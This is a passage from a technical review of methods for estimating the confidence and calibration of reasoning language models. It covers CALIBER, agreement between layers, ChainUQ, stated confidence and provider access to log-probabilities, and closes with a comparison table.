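CALIBER was clearly better calibrated than the alternatives at 7 billion parameters, but had almost no advantage at 30 billion. Its accuracy was 0.9 and 1.6 points lower than that of models trained only to answer correctly. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the "before only" method, the larger model had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to chance, apparently because it had learned to state nearly the same confidence for every question.

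The success-rate target did surprisingly well after reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.793 for the smaller model. The ranking on this test may therefore mostly reflect how hard the questions are. Finlay and colleagues didn't test whether the score can also be used to choose between chains for the same question.

Each model's checkpoint was chosen using the same 1,000 problems, so the figures above are somewhat optimistic. Results on other datasets avoid that problem. The larger model's ECE was 0.025 on GPQA, 0.111 on TriviaQA and 0.399 on SimpleQA, where only 5% of its answers were right. Its AUROCs, in the same order, were 0.731, 0.857 and 0.673. Swapping the two targets raised ECE on all three datasets for both models, in one case from 0.111 to 0.256, but it made little difference to the smaller model on mathematics.

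The chain changed the second estimate only slightly. On the other datasets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points for right answers and fell by 3.6 for wrong ones.

The method's main drawback is that it requires reinforcement learning, which needs access to the model's weights and problems with checkable answers. When Finlay and colleagues trained both estimates together from the start, the first estimate collapsed to a handful of values, so they had to train it alone for 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps. After training, the method needs only one chain and no log-probabilities.

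### Agreement between layers

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces the usual logits. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, applied the final conversion to the earlier layers as well, to find out which answer each would have given. Their score is the share of earlier layers that agree with the last:

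$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat y^{\,\ell} = \hat y^{\,L}\bigr]$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the answer from layer $\ell$. If 24 of 31 earlier layers agree with the last one, the score is 0.77, even if the final probability is 0.999.

The researchers tested Llama 2 and Mistral models on four sets of true-or-false questions. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered agreement between the layers, and wrong answers had less agreement than right ones. The layers therefore still reflected some uncertainty after the model had reasoned. When the researchers sampled 40 chains and weighted each chain's vote by its agreement score, accuracy improved by 1.8% to 4.9%, depending on the model.

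The raw predictions of the earlier layers were badly skewed. On one logic test, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B assigned more than 90% of the probability to "True" regardless of the question. Xie and colleagues corrected this by balancing each layer's predictions between the two answers. They also balanced the final predictions, which suits test sets where half the statements are true but would be hard to justify in ordinary use. The models are old and had no training in long reasoning, so the result is mainly evidence that the idea can work.

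### A trained detector with a judge

In *ChainUQ*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, with about 2 million parameters, to predict from the language model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The network marks which tokens state the conclusion so that it can treat them differently from the reasoning steps. A second stage then adjusts the score using a larger model's judgments of whether each step has support in the source text, follows from earlier steps and helps the conclusion.

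The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. The detector was trained on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. MuSiQue is a harder test of the same kind, and bAbI contains simple artificial stories.

| Score | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.469 | 0.535 | 0.598 | 0.405 |
| Best earlier trained detector | 0.749 | 0.624 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
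| ChainUQ | 0.759 | 0.625 | 0.751 | 0.658 |

Perplexity was at or near chance on most of the datasets, so the internal activations clearly added information. ChainUQ's advantage over other detectors is small. Yu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 3.1% over one earlier detector, but the average gain over the best earlier detector on each dataset is 1.8%.

The second stage had a larger effect on the training dataset, HotpotQA. Isotonic regression gave an ECE of 0.020 and a Brier score of 0.157 there, while the version with chain features gave 0.011 and 0.049. Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than the version with chain features on MuSiQue (0.017 against 0.020), as did Platt scaling on StrategyQA (0.031 against 0.033).

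A fall in the Brier score from 0.157 to 0.049 requires much better discrimination, which ordinary recalibration can't provide. The judge is a plausible source of this improvement. It has 24 billion parameters, three times as many as the model it judges, and the same judging stage supplies the labels of right and wrong. The judge's assessment of the answer could therefore influence its assessment of the steps. Comparing ChainUQ with the judge's assessment of the answer alone would show how much the internal activations contribute.

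Yu and colleagues also tuned the second stage on validation data from each dataset, so anyone applying the method to a new task would need some labelled answers. Each use requires one chain of thought, access to the model's internal activations and a call to the judge.

### Confidence in words

Users of a closed model can at least ask it how confident it is. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to choose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same base models, mostly around 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Both groups were told to reason step by step. The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

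This was not simply because they got more answers right. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version (57% against 64%), but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643).

The count of 33 may need a small correction. The main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in all 16 figures, which looks like a copying mistake. It could affect six of the 36 comparisons.

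To find out what helps, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the chains of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stated its confidence after reading the edited chain. The table gives results on TriviaQA.

| Chain | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
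| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking worsened both measures the most. Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident, but its confidence ranked answers better because it used almost only two levels, 95% and 65%, and most of the answers at 95% were right. Hedges therefore seem to affect how high the stated confidence is more than how well it ranks answers.

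Ordinary models also improved when their prompts included three examples of this exploratory reasoning. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Making the reasoning models continue for longer didn't reliably help, so the content of the chain seems to matter more than its length.

### Why this doesn't contradict the results on logits

Unlike the answer's probability, a model's stated confidence can reflect how its reasoning went. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a model is asked who founded Athenian democracy. It answers Cleisthenes wherever the researchers interrupt its reasoning, but its stated confidence falls when it considers Pericles and rises again when it rejects him. A model can assign "Cleisthenes" a probability close to 1 and still state that it is 70% confident. In Chegini and colleagues' safety tests, reasoning lowered QwQ-32B's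 recall when the score came from label probabilities but raised it when the score came from stated confidence.

The comparisons also differ. Studies of logits mostly compare a model's scores with and without reasoning, while Yoon and colleagues mainly compare two kinds of reasoning. Their ordinary models gave poor confidence scores to begin with. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, chose the band around 85% or the one around 95% for more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models' Brier scores were worse at the end of a chain of thought than with no chain.

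*Thinking Out Loud* shows that the favourable result depends on the task and the model. On AIME problems, ECE fell from 0.752 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.240 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and to 0.183 for a version with further reinforcement learning. AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813 and then 0.928. On SimpleQA, however, the same three models had ECEs of 0.623, 0.702 and 0.624, and their AUROCs were all about 0.61. The larger DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE on SimpleQA than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, at 0.324 against 0.515.

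The smaller reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. On two sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B left only 76, but R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was little or no more accurate. These results differ from Yoon and colleagues' findings on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, probably in part because SimpleQA is so much harder. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models seldom state a confidence below 55%, and even 55% is far too high when only about 7% of the answers are right.

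### Which models still return log-probabilities?

Many of these methods are impossible if the provider doesn't return log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so their log-probabilities are unavailable. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so developers may still be able to read a score from a direct answer.

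Some older models gave only partial access to log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but several of these models gave an error when users also requested the alternatives. The chosen token's log-probability alone isn't enough for temperature scaling, or for a verification score that compares "yes" with "no".

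Google appears to have stopped returning log-probabilities from its Gemini 3 models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault and was told that the service was working as intended and no longer returned them for "3.X models". An earlier thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message returned when a user requests log-probabilities from the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The two threads agree, though forum posts are weaker evidence than official documentation.

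Operators who need logits after a chain of thought can run an open-weight model themselves. With a closed reasoning model, they can ask it to state its confidence or sample several answers. They could also have a second model that does return log-probabilities check the answer.

### What each method needs

The table summarises the evidence for each method. "Selection" means choosing among chains for the same question.

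| Method | Requirements | Chains per question | Calibration | Abstention | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | Logits or scores, about 50 labelled answers | 1 | Good on similar questions | Sets a threshold but rarely improves the ranking | No benefit expected |
| Token probabilities of the whole chain | Log-probabilities | 1 | Better than answer tokens, poor on hard problems | Mixed | Little gain as vote weights |
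| Verification score | Log-probabilities, a short extra query | 1 | Mixed | Mixed | Small gain |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Open weights, labelled answers, about five extra runs | 1 | Good on hard arithmetic after tuning | No direct evidence | No evidence |
| CALIBER | Reinforcement learning | 1 | Good, except on very hard factual questions | Good on mathematics and trivia | No evidence |
| Agreement between layers | Access to every layer, one-token answers | 1, or 40 for voting | Limited evidence from older models | Wrong answers score lower | Gains on true-or-false questions |
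| ChainUQ | Internal activations, labelled answers, a judge model | 1 | Good | Moderate to good | No evidence |
| Stated confidence | A prompt | 1 | Better in reasoning models, poor on very hard factual questions | Useful, but ties prevent strict thresholds | Very small gain |
| Answer share | Repeated sampling | About 10 to 50 | Depends on training and task | Good on mathematics, fails when chains share a mistake | Strong, as the majority vote |
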